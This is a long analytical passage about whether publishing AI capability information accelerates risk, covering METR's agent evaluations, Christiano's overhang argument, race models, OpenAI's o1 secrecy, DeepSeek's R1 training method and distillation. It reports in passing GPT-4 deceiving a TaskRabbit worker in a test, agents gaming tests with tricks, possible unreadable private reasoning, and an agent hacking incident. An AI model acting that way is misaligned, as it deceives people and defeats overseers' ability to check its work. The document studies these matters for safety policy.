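The episode bears on the LessWrong writer's question because describing the idea in the summer of 2020 had little visible effect on developers, while a large, systematic demonstration in January 2022 spread quickly. This fits the claim that untested ideas have little value. An advocate of caution could therefore let people argue freely about agency and still want them to think hard before publishing a convincing experiment.

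### Did talking about agents bring them sooner?

By 2026 agents had become ordinary products. People use them to write whole programs, run experiments on other AI models and tackle unsolved problems in mathematics. The LessWrong writer feared that public argument would bring this about sooner, and we can now ask whether it did.

The dates suggest that it made little difference whether the LessWrong writer discussed agent designs openly. Christiano had published posts in 2015 and 2016 describing AI systems that reason in steps and divide hard tasks into easier ones. He considers this essentially the form that looked most promising in 2023, but the models of the time were far too weak to use the idea. Gwern's bibliography includes a 2021 paper on a language model that browses the web and a 2022 paper on combining reasoning with action, so researchers were already publishing designs for agents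 before the LessWrong writer asked whether it was safe to discuss them.

Programmers also needed no persuading that agents were worth building, and any company can see the appeal of software that finishes a job instead of giving advice about it. LangChain, a toolkit for connecting language models to other software, and AutoGPT, which gives a model a goal and lets it run in a loop, both became popular before they worked well. Christiano notes that people developed such tools several times independently. Developers lacked reliable models, and no argument about the importance of agency would have supplied them.

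Public argument could also have had less direct effects. Some alignment researchers, such as Christiano, took jobs at AI companies and brought their ideas with them. Years of talk about enormously powerful AI may also have attracted founders and investors, which is closer to the worry in the writer's footnote. The effect on ambition and funding could be much larger than the effect on technique, and harder to detect.

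The companies that built the first useful agents might hold better evidence in dated memos, messages and design documents. Weart could reconstruct the fission episode because the physicists' letters and cables survived. A memo that cited a forum argument shortly before a team started work on agents would be evidence that the argument had an effect. It would also be evidence of an effect if developers who read the forums built agents earlier than equally well-equipped developers who didn't. If both groups built them at the same time, the argument probably changed little. The public evidence so far, including the gamers on 4chan, suggests that it changed little, but nobody has made the comparison properly.

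The benefits of open discussion are just as hard to trace. They would be tests, safeguards or laws that were ready earlier because somebody took the argument seriously. The clearest candidate is the evaluation group that later became METR. Christiano helped set it up and encouraged it to test language-model agents. It was doing so by 2023, when AutoGPT and its imitators still failed at most of what people asked of them. He also wanted the group to publish more of its findings, because he thought the gain in understanding would far outweigh any acceleration of AI development.

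## Publishing measurements of what AI agents can do

METR began as ARC Evals, a small team at Christiano's nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. Early on, METR called the work experimental and said the team was still learning how to do it. In 2023 the team tested whether models such as GPT-4 and Claude could keep themselves going as agents without human help, for instance by earning money, renting computers and running more AI systems on them.

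Such a test is informative only if it brings out what the model can do, so Beth Barnes and the team she led had to build good agents and study closely where those agents failed. Their findings could warn governments and the public that agents were becoming dangerous, but could also show developers which designs worked and what to fix next.

This had already happened on a small scale. ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work* reports that a description of the tests in GPT-4's system card, OpenAI's account of the model's risks, inspired Toran Bruce Richards, who created AutoGPT. ARC Evals thought a similar project would soon have appeared anyway, because LangChain's developers had started earlier and independently.

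The fuller report that ARC Evals published in August 2023 left out complete records of what the agents did and detailed accounts of their strengths and weaknesses. It also gave the number of agents that completed each task instead of a score for each model, which made it harder for companies to compete for the top place. The team's best guess was that publishing everything would reduce risk and that most people with a stake in the matter would approve. The team withheld the details because some reviewers had significant concerns and there had been little public debate.

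The team could still publish the redacted material later, and meanwhile it planned to share some of it with policymakers and AI companies. Those companies were the developers best able to use it, so the redactions mainly kept it from everyone else. According to METR's *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee*, the team also appointed a committee that had no legal power over the team but could criticise it publicly.

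### Four hazards of testing

A few months earlier, in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) had listed four ways that testing for dangerous abilities could itself do harm. The group, which included Christiano and researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, strongly favoured such tests.

| Hazard | How testing could cause it | Suggested precaution |
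|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities spread | Test materials or results help other people produce the same abilities | Take care over what to share |
| Competitive pressure | A developer learns that it is behind and neglects safety to catch up | Tell rivals about a model's abilities only when it passes a high threshold |
| Superficial safety | Developers train models to pass the tests | Keep some tests private |
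| Harm during a test | A model deceives people or escapes | Set safety rules for testers |

Several kinds of information pose the first hazard. Results can encourage someone to start a weapons programme by showing what is possible. Hacking problems written to test a model can also be used to train one. Techniques for drawing out an ability in one model may work on others, and ARC Evals' unpublished transcripts fall into this category. Finally, researchers sometimes train a model to be dangerous so they can study it. Shevlane and colleagues compared the more inventive work of this kind to experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

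Testing an AI agent could cause harm in 2023. In one test of GPT-4, the model wrote deceptive messages that went to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. In its later tests of agents, ARC Evals told its staff to stop before an agent contacted anyone who had not consented. When it tested whether an agent could trick someone into giving up a password, a staff member played the victim.

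Apart from the concern that publishing helps developers build better agents, one reason to keep safety tests secret is that models may pass a public test because they have seen the answers, which would make them only superficially safe. But if a test is private, outsiders can't check whether it was a good one.

### One day now for half a day later

In July 2023, in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano argued for sharing the tests, the results and frank descriptions of what agents did well and badly. He would also share small improvements in agent design when they were hard to separate from the results. His two main arguments, either of which he considered sufficient, were that speeding up work on agents would do little or no harm and that understanding agents better would do a lot of good.

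His first argument concerns what he calls an overhang. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. If they spent only millions on turning those models into agents, a little extra money could later produce a large, rapid capability jump, when the underlying models were already powerful. Working on agents sooner would use up the easy improvements, so progress would be slower later on.

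Let *r* be the number of days that come back later for each day of speed-up now. Christiano guessed that *r* was about 0.5, with anything from 0 to 0.9 plausible. He also guessed that a day in the later period, when AI systems are very powerful, is worth about two present days. Speeding up by one day therefore costs one present day and returns *r* later days worth two each:

net effect = 2*r* − 1

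| *r* | Net effect, in present days |
|---|---|
| 0 | A loss of 1 |
| 0.5 | No gain or loss |
| 0.9 | A gain of 0.8 |

Suppose that without publication, the world would have 1,000 days with weak agents and then 300 days with powerful ones before AI could cause a catastrophe. Publication shortens the first period by 100 days. If *r* is 0.5, the second period grows by 50 days. The dangerous systems arrive 50 days sooner, but people have 350 days instead of 300 to study powerful agents and write laws about them. If a day with powerful agents counts twice as much as a day with weak ones, the 50 days gained offset the 100 days lost.

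### Where the numbers come from

Christiano starts from the fact that *r* must average zero across every kind of progress. If everything that contributes to AI happened a day earlier, powerful AI would also arrive exactly a day earlier, and none of that day would be recovered later. *r* is above zero for a neglected area, because people could easily have expanded it later, and below zero for a heavily funded one. He put *r* above zero for software improvements and well below zero for improvements in the quantity and quality of computing hardware.

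He thought something similar happened when companies rushed to buy existing chips. They could train bigger models the next year, but a further increase would have to wait until manufacturers made more chips, and the one after that until they built new factories.

Some people argue the opposite, that early progress creates momentum and speeds up later progress. One commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that people who practise building agents now will know how to get more out of the next model. Christiano thought theory and the previous ten years of AI both counted against the momentum view, but he admitted the issue was not straightforward.

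He valued later days more highly because safety researchers learn more from systems that resemble the ones they are worried about, and because politicians respond to what AI can already do. He thought one extra day for policy work in 2023 was far better than two a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times.

In general, the net value of publishing is *vr* − 1, where *v* is the value of a later day measured in present days, so publication breaks even when *r* = 1/*v*. If a later day is worth four present ones, publication breaks even if it gives back a quarter of a day. If a later day is worth no more than a present one, none of Christiano's values for *r* is high enough. He wrote that getting back half a day would probably be a good trade, which implies a *v* somewhat above two.

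Nobody has measured *r* or *v*, and both have probably changed since 2023. Companies now spend heavily on agents, so by Christiano's reasoning the *r* for further work on them should be lower, and it could be negative. AI systems also do more of the research, which Christiano noted makes later time more valuable but also harder to get back. For example, *v* might rise to four while *r* fell to 0.25, which would again leave no gain or loss. In 2026 METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but *r* can't be calculated from that assessment, because nobody knows how fast AI would have improved if people had done less work on agents in 2023.

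### Why understanding might matter more than speed

The formula leaves out the benefits of the information itself, which are the main basis of Christiano's case. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were five to ten times the harm from acceleration. He also believed that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent.

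A developer that underestimates its own model may not protect it well enough from theft. It may also wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from real use, and so trust the results of a test that the model detected. Governments are unlikely to act on dangers they don't know about. Christiano thought information about capabilities would influence policy more than it would influence investment or researchers' interests.

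He thought publishing would do little harm, for several reasons. People who work with language models daily already have a good sense of what they can do, so a published test mostly informs everyone else. The companies trying hardest to speed up AI were already short of chips and trained staff, and more enthusiasm would do little to relieve those shortages. He also thought recent progress had come mainly from making models larger and more efficient, which did not require detailed knowledge of their weaknesses.

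Christiano estimates that the benefits are five times the harms, so he could have overestimated the benefits fourfold and still be right to recommend publication. But the benefits depend on people doing something useful with the information, which is much harder to predict than whether developers will read it.

METR has since moved in the direction he wanted. As of 2026, it describes its purpose as informing the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, and it regularly publishes estimates of the length of tasks that the leading models can complete.

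### Would agents remain easy to follow?

Christiano also thought agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. An agent such as AutoGPT breaks a job into steps that a person can understand, and at each step the language model does roughly what it predicts a person would approve of. If agents work well, developers can get the same ability from a weaker model, which he thought was less likely to be secretly pursuing goals of its own.

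Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted in a comment on the post that agents would stay like this. He predicted that developers would get better agents by end-to-end reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts whole tasks in a complicated setting and training strengthens whatever led to success. Nobody has to specify the steps or be able to follow them. For example, when an agent repairs a program under Christiano's approach, people can read the plan and object to a bad step. End-to-end training instead rewards the agent if the program passes its tests, even if the agent used a trick to pass them.

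Habryka thought this was among the worst ways for AI to develop, because the resulting agents would be so hard for people to check. He expected models to do more of their reasoning internally and their written reasoning to become a less reliable guide to it. He still thought sharing information about capabilities was good on the whole, but he objected to treating faster progress on agents as harmless.

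Christiano replied that end-to-end training would probably make only a marginal difference to how well agents worked. He expected the advantage of writing out reasoning and using tools to keep growing, and he offered to bet on it. He also predicted that models trained end to end would still work in steps that looked understandable and would still use software made for people.

Habryka was right about the training. By 2025 developers were relying heavily on reinforcement learning, which made far more than a marginal difference, and start-ups were making environments for them to train agents in. But Christiano was largely right about what the agents would look like. Agents in 2026 still write out much of their reasoning, use ordinary software, and do much better on hard problems when they can reason at length.

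It is also unclear whether people can trust what the agents write. In the interview *The most important graph in AI right now*, Barnes discussed the possibility that a model rewarded only for correct answers could start reasoning in a way people can't follow, perhaps in something like a private language. She thought some examples OpenAI had published showed signs of a problem.

Some of the advantage Christiano saw remains, because investigators can still examine agents' reasoning after something goes wrong. In 2026 METR did this for a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, though being able to read the agents' reasoning had not prevented it.

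### A survey of 47 people

Christiano wrote that he would become more sceptical if most people in a relevant community turned out to oppose sharing. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy soon put a similar question to some of them. She wanted to invite researchers to apply for funding to measure what systems built from language models could do in the real world. She thought this would speed up AI somewhat but do more good than harm, and she wanted to make sure she was not falling for the unilateralist's curse.

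In September 2023 Cotra wrote to 47 fairly senior people who had worked full time on reducing the risk from AI for several years. She asked whether, ignoring opportunity cost, running the request for proposals would be "positive or negative" according to their "all-things-considered view." She published the results in November.

| Answer | People |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
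| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |
| No reply | 17 |

The 25 favourable answers were 83% of the 30 replies and 53% of the people asked, so a majority was in favour even if everyone who did not reply was against the idea. But support was less enthusiastic than one might infer from the total. When Cotra asked for people's first instinct, 11 of the 30 said they felt torn or found the matter complicated.

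Cotra chose whom to ask, told them what she wanted to do and why, and did not make the survey anonymous. She also had a lot of influence over funding in the field. A reader objected that an independent group should have run the survey. Christiano, one of the respondents, is married to Cotra, so she barred ARC Evals from applying for the money. Most respondents said they had well-developed views of their own, but people in the same small field may still make the same mistakes.

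Soares answered that he had no idea whether the plan was good. He agreed that people probably needed to see what AI could do, but he feared that tests would miss the real problems and make everyone feel safer than they were. He also thought nobody had a workable plan for responding to dangerous results. He expected developers either to train the warning signs away and carry on, or to realise they were in serious trouble and slow down drastically. He would have preferred to work on hard limits straight away.

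This is a serious objection to Christiano's ratio of five or ten to one, because publishing even an accurate warning brings few benefits if nobody acts on it.

Habryka leaned in favour but said it depended on what the money paid for. He thought spending $5 million to train an advanced model in a wide variety of games would be bad because it would produce a better agent, but that projects costing less than about $1 million were probably worthwhile. The survey therefore supports funding measurements in general, but it had no question about whether ARC Evals should publish its transcripts.

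### When it is dangerous to know a rival's strength

Christiano was mostly concerned with whether information helps developers build better agents. Shevlane and colleagues also worried that a developer might take more risks after learning how its rivals are doing. They cited a mathematical model from *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), in which this happens only in certain kinds of race.

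Two states compete to build a powerful technology. The model applies equally well to two companies. Each has a research capability *x*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety takes effort away from the race, so a competitor's performance is *k* = *x* − *s*. Competitor 1 wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

Here *m* is the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is 0, the winner is random. When *m* is very large, even a tiny lead in performance is enough to win.

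The winner then uses the technology. With probability *s* this goes well, and otherwise a disaster affects both sides. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *η* to the loser, where *η* is enmity, or how much a side minds losing. A disaster is worth 0 to both.

If two equally capable competitors with an enmity of 0.9 both choose full safety, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.55. The next table shows what happens if only one of them lowers its safety to 0.9.

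| Decisiveness *m* | Its chance of winning | Its expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0.52 |
| 6 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.89 |

At *m* = 1 it does worse than before, because a slightly better chance of winning is not worth a 10% risk of ruining its own victory. At *m* = 6 it does better, and its rival has the same incentive, so both lower their safety further.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compared races in which competitors know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. When capabilities are public, a competitor that is far behind has less reason to cut corners on safety, because it can see that doing so won't help. But two close competitors can see that a small sacrifice of safety might decide the race. In an extremely decisive race with an enmity of 0.9, a leader whose capability is ahead by 0.45 chooses a safety level of 0.5, while one ahead by only 0.09 chooses 0.1.

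When each side knows only its own capability, the danger comes mainly from weak competitors. They take risks because they assume they are behind, even if their rival is just as weak. In the main example, with *η* = 0.9 and *μ* = 1.44, this private knowledge is more dangerous than public knowledge until *m* reaches about 6, and less dangerous above that. It is always at least as safe for neither side to know even its own capability, but that is impractical for an AI company.

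In general, a race is more dangerous when it is more decisive, when the competitors are bitter enemies, or when the loser can also cause a disaster.

The missile race of the 1950s shows the danger of leaving a rival to guess. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were producing missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959, and America rushed to build its own. By 1961, the Americans had discovered that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles to their 40. America kept building anyway, and had built more than 1,000 by 1965.

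In a summary for a general audience, Emery-Xu and colleagues concluded that revealing capabilities is better than hiding them unless a race is highly decisive. They warned readers not to rely too much on any single model, including theirs. Nobody knows the value of *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate a low value with new fields in which progress is mostly luck, and a high value with improvements to an existing technology. The value for AI is probably higher in 2026 than it was in 2023, because the leading companies are improving broadly similar systems. Several of these companies are also close together in the race, which is when public knowledge does the most harm.

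Tests of a product already on sale add little to this danger, because rivals can try the product themselves. Rivals learn more from tests of an unreleased AI system. The theoretical model also treats each side's capability as fixed, although AI companies can react to news by raising money or hiring people. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a newer model, which allows for a delay before rivals can observe a company's internal progress. It assumes that the risk also begins only after that delay, but a company can have an accident with an AI system it has not released.

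Some experimental evidence supports the idea that competitors who are behind take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race were drawn to unsafe development when it gave them a chance to catch up. They chose it less often when the risk to themselves was high. Playing a game is very different from running a company with billions of dollars at stake, but the result suggests that a company that learns it is behind may respond by developing AI less safely.

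### Warnings that speed up a rival

Publishing only a warning, without revealing how good the model is, may not avoid this problem. Ding (2026) points out in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* that finding a dangerous ability is itself a sign of progress, so a rival may take the danger seriously and still speed up.

In Ding's model, a laboratory that has found a danger can warn the public or stay silent. A warning lets other people prepare, for example by repairing vulnerable software. Advanced laboratories have more to lose if a rival catches up, so they stay silent more often. Because the rival knows this, it treats a warning as weaker evidence that the laboratory is ahead, and it may speed up after only some warnings.

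Ding works through an example with invented numbers. With a moderate reward for reporting, 18% of advanced laboratories that find a danger warn the public, compared with 28% of less advanced ones. The rival speeds up after 61% of warnings, but the risk of an accident still falls slightly. With a larger reward, more laboratories warn the public, but the rival speeds up after every warning and the risk rises.

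Ding shows that a laboratory's voluntary warnings reduce risk on average if it gets no outside reward for them and would itself suffer from an accident. Because a warning can speed up a rival, such a laboratory would issue one only if it prevented more harm than it caused. An independent evaluator such as METR has no lead to lose, so its willingness to publish does not show that publishing reduces risk.

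Laboratories could also warn defenders in confidence. When Ding adds this option to the first example, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and accident risk falls more than six times as much, even though the confidential reports reach fewer defenders than public ones would.

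## How long OpenAI's reasoning method stayed secret

In 2019 OpenAI published the method behind GPT-2 but withheld the finished model. In March 2023 it sold access to GPT-4 but revealed very little about how it had built the model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described GPT-4 as a Transformer that predicted the next word and had been trained further with human feedback. The report left out the model's size, the hardware, the amount of compute, the training data and the details of the training method.

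The GPT-4 Technical Report did reveal that OpenAI had accurately predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the compute or less. A rival deciding whether to spend a fortune on a larger model now knew that it could use cheap experiments to estimate how well the model would perform.

### Safety or profit?

OpenAI said it withheld details because of both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. Either motive would lead a company to leave out the same details, so a reader can't tell from the omissions which one mattered more.

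Other companies have given safety reasons too. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, cite Anthropic's statement that it rarely published capability research because it did not want to speed up AI, and a suggestion by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, that the industry might have to stop publishing openly. But they point out that papers attract investors and talented researchers. A company that withholds a paper gives up those benefits, which is slight evidence that its safety reasons are sincere, although it may expect to gain more by keeping its rivals ignorant.

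Google DeepMind's publication policy, as the Financial Times described it in 2025, looks more commercial. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the original Transformer paper today. According to Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind replied that its rules save researchers wasted effort by telling them early what they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

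The length of the embargo suggests a commercial motive. Six months is long enough to release a product first, but a dangerous method is unlikely to become safe in that time unless somebody is building a defence. The choice of papers also suggests a commercial motive. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, and safety is an unlikely reason to hide that. DeepMind also reportedly held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The motive in that case is harder to judge, because publishing the work would have embarrassed a competitor but might also have helped people attack ChatGPT.

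Outsiders seldom know even this much, since companies don't usually announce that they have withheld a paper. Wasil and colleagues recommended that laboratories set up review boards and keep unpublished findings in private, time-stamped repositories. If a board also recorded its reasons, somebody could check years later whether it had withheld a finding out of concern about danger or about sales. The motive matters for forecasting because a commercial secret lasts only as long as it is profitable to keep, and a company that is behind may profit from giving its methods away.

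### From Q* to o1

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two people familiar with the matter, who said that several researchers had written to the board beforehand about a powerful discovery that they thought could threaten humanity. Hetzner's *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (2023) gave the project's name as Q*.

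People tried to work out the method from the name Q\*. The forum post *Possible OpenAI's Q\* breakthrough* gives a popular guess that OpenAI had combined Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, with A\*, a procedure for searching through possible routes. The post also notes that the news had already been denied, that the system had supposedly mastered only grade-school mathematics, and that academics had been exploring similar ideas for some time.

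The public got its first proof ten months later, when OpenAI released a preview of a model called o1. The other companies in the table are Chinese AI developers.

| Date | Event | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Press reports about Q* | OpenAI might have found something important |
| February 2024 | DeepSeek published the training algorithm it later used for its R1 model | One way to train a model to reason, but not how far it could go |
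| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI released o1-preview | The approach worked, how well it worked, and roughly what it was |
| November 2024 | Alibaba released a preview of its reasoning model QwQ-32B | A rival could already do something similar |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek and Moonshot AI published papers on R1 and Kimi k1.5 | Methods good enough to match o1 |

*Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) described o1 as a model that produces a long chain of thought before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for very good American high-school mathematicians, the earlier model GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems with one attempt at each, o1-preview solved 44.6%, and the full o1 solved 74.4%. This was a jump in mathematical capability, but on some writing tasks people did not prefer o1-preview's answers to GPT-4o's.

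OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning to improve the model's chains of thought, but not which problems it trained the model on, which algorithm it used or how it calculated rewards. It also hid the raw chains of thought from users and showed them a summary that the model wrote. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison found it frustrating that developers had to pay for text they weren't allowed to read.

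OpenAI again had mixed motives for hiding the raw reasoning from customers. It hoped to read the reasoning for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating a user. Training the model to keep its reasoning polite and acceptable might teach it to conceal such signs, so OpenAI wanted to leave the reasoning unfiltered but did not want customers to see it in that form. It also cited competitive advantage. Raw reasoning would have been excellent material for training a rival's model.

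### A simple method

The method that DeepSeek-AI described in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) was surprisingly simple. The researchers began with a large language model that had learned to predict text and gave it questions with answers that a computer could check, such as mathematics problems and programming exercises. The model wrote out some reasoning and then an answer, and a program rewarded it for being correct and using the right format, without anyone grading the individual steps.

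For each question, the model made 16 attempts, and the training algorithm compared each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward for this attempt − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 attempts are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write text like the correct attempts and less likely to write text like the wrong ones. If all 16 attempts are right, or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison, so the questions have to be ones it answers correctly only some of the time.

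After 10,400 rounds of training, or about 5.3 million attempts, the model's AIME score had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers had become longer, and it had started checking its work and trying different approaches. The output of this version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make the finished R1, DeepSeek added several thousand examples of readable reasoning and further training on a wider range of tasks. R1 scored 79.8%, so the additions improved its general usefulness much more than its mathematics.

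*Kimi k1.5* (2025), by Moonshot AI's Kimi Team, reported a score of 77.5% without tree search, which systematically explores many branches of a solution, or separate models to judge unfinished solutions. Anyone who had guessed in 2023 that search was essential would have been attempting something harder than necessary. OpenAI may still have used a different method, since different methods can reach the same score.

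These results are strong evidence that a few ideas can produce a large gain, because DeepSeek's model improved from 15.6% to 77.9% without getting any bigger. The researchers concluded that a model trained only to predict text already has considerable potential for reasoning, and that developers can bring it out with hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough compute. Other companies had similar models, so some of them may have needed only a new training method to make a jump, without knowing it.

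### What OpenAI gave away by releasing o1

If Q* led to o1, as many people believe, OpenAI had an early result by November 2023. The intervals in the next table start from that month.

| Information | When outsiders got it | Time since the reports about Q* |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI might have a breakthrough | November 2023 | None |
| The approach works, and how well | September 2024 | Nearly 10 months |
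| The direction, reinforcement learning on chains of thought | September 2024 | Nearly 10 months |
| A full method that matches o1 | January 2025 | 14 months |

A system that could solve grade-school problems in 2023 was far weaker than o1, so OpenAI did not hide o1 itself for ten months. OpenAI presumably spent much of that time improving the system. The full method stayed secret for only about four months after o1's release.

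OpenAI ended much of the secrecy itself. Its announcement included graphs in which o1's score rose steadily with more training compute and with more time spent thinking. A rival could infer from these that a large investment would probably be worthwhile. OpenAI also published several of o1-preview's chains of thought as examples, which showed other developers what to aim for.

The Kimi researchers credited OpenAI with the idea and wrote that earlier published work had not produced competitive results. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, a news article about the two January papers, also describes o1 as the pioneer. The announcement therefore seems likely to have saved rivals some time, much as the bombing of Hiroshima showed Soviet scientists that an atomic bomb was possible.

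It is uncertain how much earlier DeepSeek produced R1 because of what OpenAI disclosed. DeepSeek had published its training algorithm seven months before o1 came out, so it must have been missing something else. It may have needed a better starting model, which it did not release until December 2024. In that case, it would have produced R1 at about the same time without OpenAI's help. Or it may have needed a reason to believe that such a simple method would work on a large scale, in which case OpenAI's announcement could have saved it a year. DeepSeek's internal plans from the summer of 2024 would help settle the question.

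### Did DeepSeek copy o1?

R1 appeared so soon after o1 that some people suspected DeepSeek of distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. For example, a developer might send 100,000 mathematics problems to a stronger model, collect the worked solutions and train its own model to write similar ones. The developer's model can gain much of the stronger model's ability even if the developer never learns how the stronger model was trained. DeepSeek openly used distillation to pass R1's abilities on to smaller models.

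In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) formally accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from American models. The companies had allegedly used intermediaries to get around restrictions on access. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and said that DeepSeek had used it to train R1.

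The agencies' published details don't explain R1's original success. The agencies named twelve American models that DeepSeek had distilled, and o1 was not among them. Most of the twelve, including GPT-5, came out after R1, so their outputs can only have gone into later versions. GPT-4o was available in time, but it solved only 9.3% of the AIME problems, and imitating it could hardly have produced a model that solved 77.9%. The skills DeepSeek allegedly extracted were mostly in other areas, such as legal work and creative writing. The agencies dated Moonshot's campaign to "at least mid-2025", several months after Kimi k1.5 came out.

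DeepSeek wrote that it had not intentionally added text generated by OpenAI's models during the final phase of training its starting model. It acknowledged that some web pages it had collected contained many answers from those models, which may have helped indirectly. Other people also tried the method, so the evidence for it doesn't rest on DeepSeek's word alone. *QwenLong-L1* (2025) cites TinyZero, a small reproduction of R1-Zero from the same month as DeepSeek's paper, and a later 2025 project that used reinforcement learning to surpass o1-preview with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the size of GPT-2. The later project could build on DeepSeek's work, but the reproduction suggests that the method doesn't depend on reasoning stolen from OpenAI's models.

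An ordinary leak is harder to rule out, since an engineer could pass on a useful hint without any sign of it appearing in a paper. But DeepSeek and Moonshot published similar methods within days of each other, and both could read OpenAI's announcement. Independent work in the direction OpenAI had revealed is enough to explain what happened. Hiding o1's chains of thought probably stopped rivals from training on them directly, but it could not stop anyone from finding a way to produce their own.

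### Distillation since R1

Distillation appears to have become more important since then. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using the outputs of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways, partly to compensate for restrictions on buying chips. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

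Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July 2026. It is common and not in itself illegal, and even the American agencies called it legitimate and useful in research. The agencies objected to its scale and to companies evading restrictions and breaking the terms on which American developers sell access.

The agencies' accusations explain more about recent models than about R1. The agencies said Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and that companies distilling on this scale develop leading models much faster and more cheaply.

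One way to measure how far open models, whose weights anyone can download, lag behind closed ones is to compare test scores. R1 beat o1's AIME score about four months after OpenAI announced it, so on that test the lag was about four months. Tests may make open models look better than they are, particularly if distillation teaches a model to do well on the kinds of question that tests contain. The comparison also leaves out models that companies have not released. For those, the calculation is:

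lag behind the best internal model = release gap + lag behind the best public model

If a company uses a model internally for five months before selling it, a rival that is three months behind the public version is eight months behind the company.

Distillation can't reduce the release gap, because a rival can't collect answers from a model it can't use. A company that fears distillation therefore has a reason to release its best models later, or not at all, which would make hidden jumps larger. Some defences against distillation could also make released models harder for outsiders to measure. The American agencies advised companies to watch for sudden heavy use and to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. An independent tester who sends thousands of similar questions might be mistaken for a distiller, receive altered answers, and unknowingly publish misleading results.

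### How much time secrecy can buy

Once a company has released a product, withholding the method seems to delay well-equipped rivals by a few months. A method that matched o1 appeared about four months after o1's release, though one case is weak evidence for a general rule. Keeping the product private as well can lengthen the delay. The January papers came 14 months after the reports about Q*, which is within the two months to two years that Ord estimated it took for key ideas to leak from the atomic bomb projects.

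Smaller groups could reproduce R1-Zero within weeks because DeepSeek had published its method. If DeepSeek and Moonshot had also kept their methods secret, the leading companies might all have had reasoning models by early 2025 while university researchers, including those working on safety, were still guessing about tree search. But DeepSeek also released R1's weights, and it acknowledged that further training could weaken a public model's safety protections.

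A method may stay secret much longer if no product reveals that it works, or if it needs more compute than any rival has. OpenAI's experience suggests that a company shouldn't count on keeping its method secret for long after a public launch. If it wants to use its lead to make a system safer, it should do most of that work before the launch, because it may have only about four months afterwards.

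## AI 2027 and forecasts of a secret jump

A lead of a few months, like the one OpenAI had with o1, would matter far more if AI systems were doing most of the research. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a widely read story of about 50 pages set in the near future, describes how that might happen. In it, a company automates its own research while the public uses older models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his four co-authors meant it as a prediction, not a recommendation. They drew on trends in computing power and test scores, about 25 tabletop exercises, and comments from more than 100 people.

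### A company that automates its own research

The company, OpenBrain, is a fictional American one whose competitors are three to nine months behind. It concentrates on models that help with AI research, so each model speeds up work on the next. The speeds in the table compare OpenBrain's progress on algorithms, which means improvements to its training methods, with the progress its staff would make without AI.

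| Date in the story | Best internal model | Speed of algorithmic progress | Best OpenBrain model the public can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times | Agent-0, then Agent-1 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times | Agent-1 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times | Agent-1 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 times | Agent-1 |
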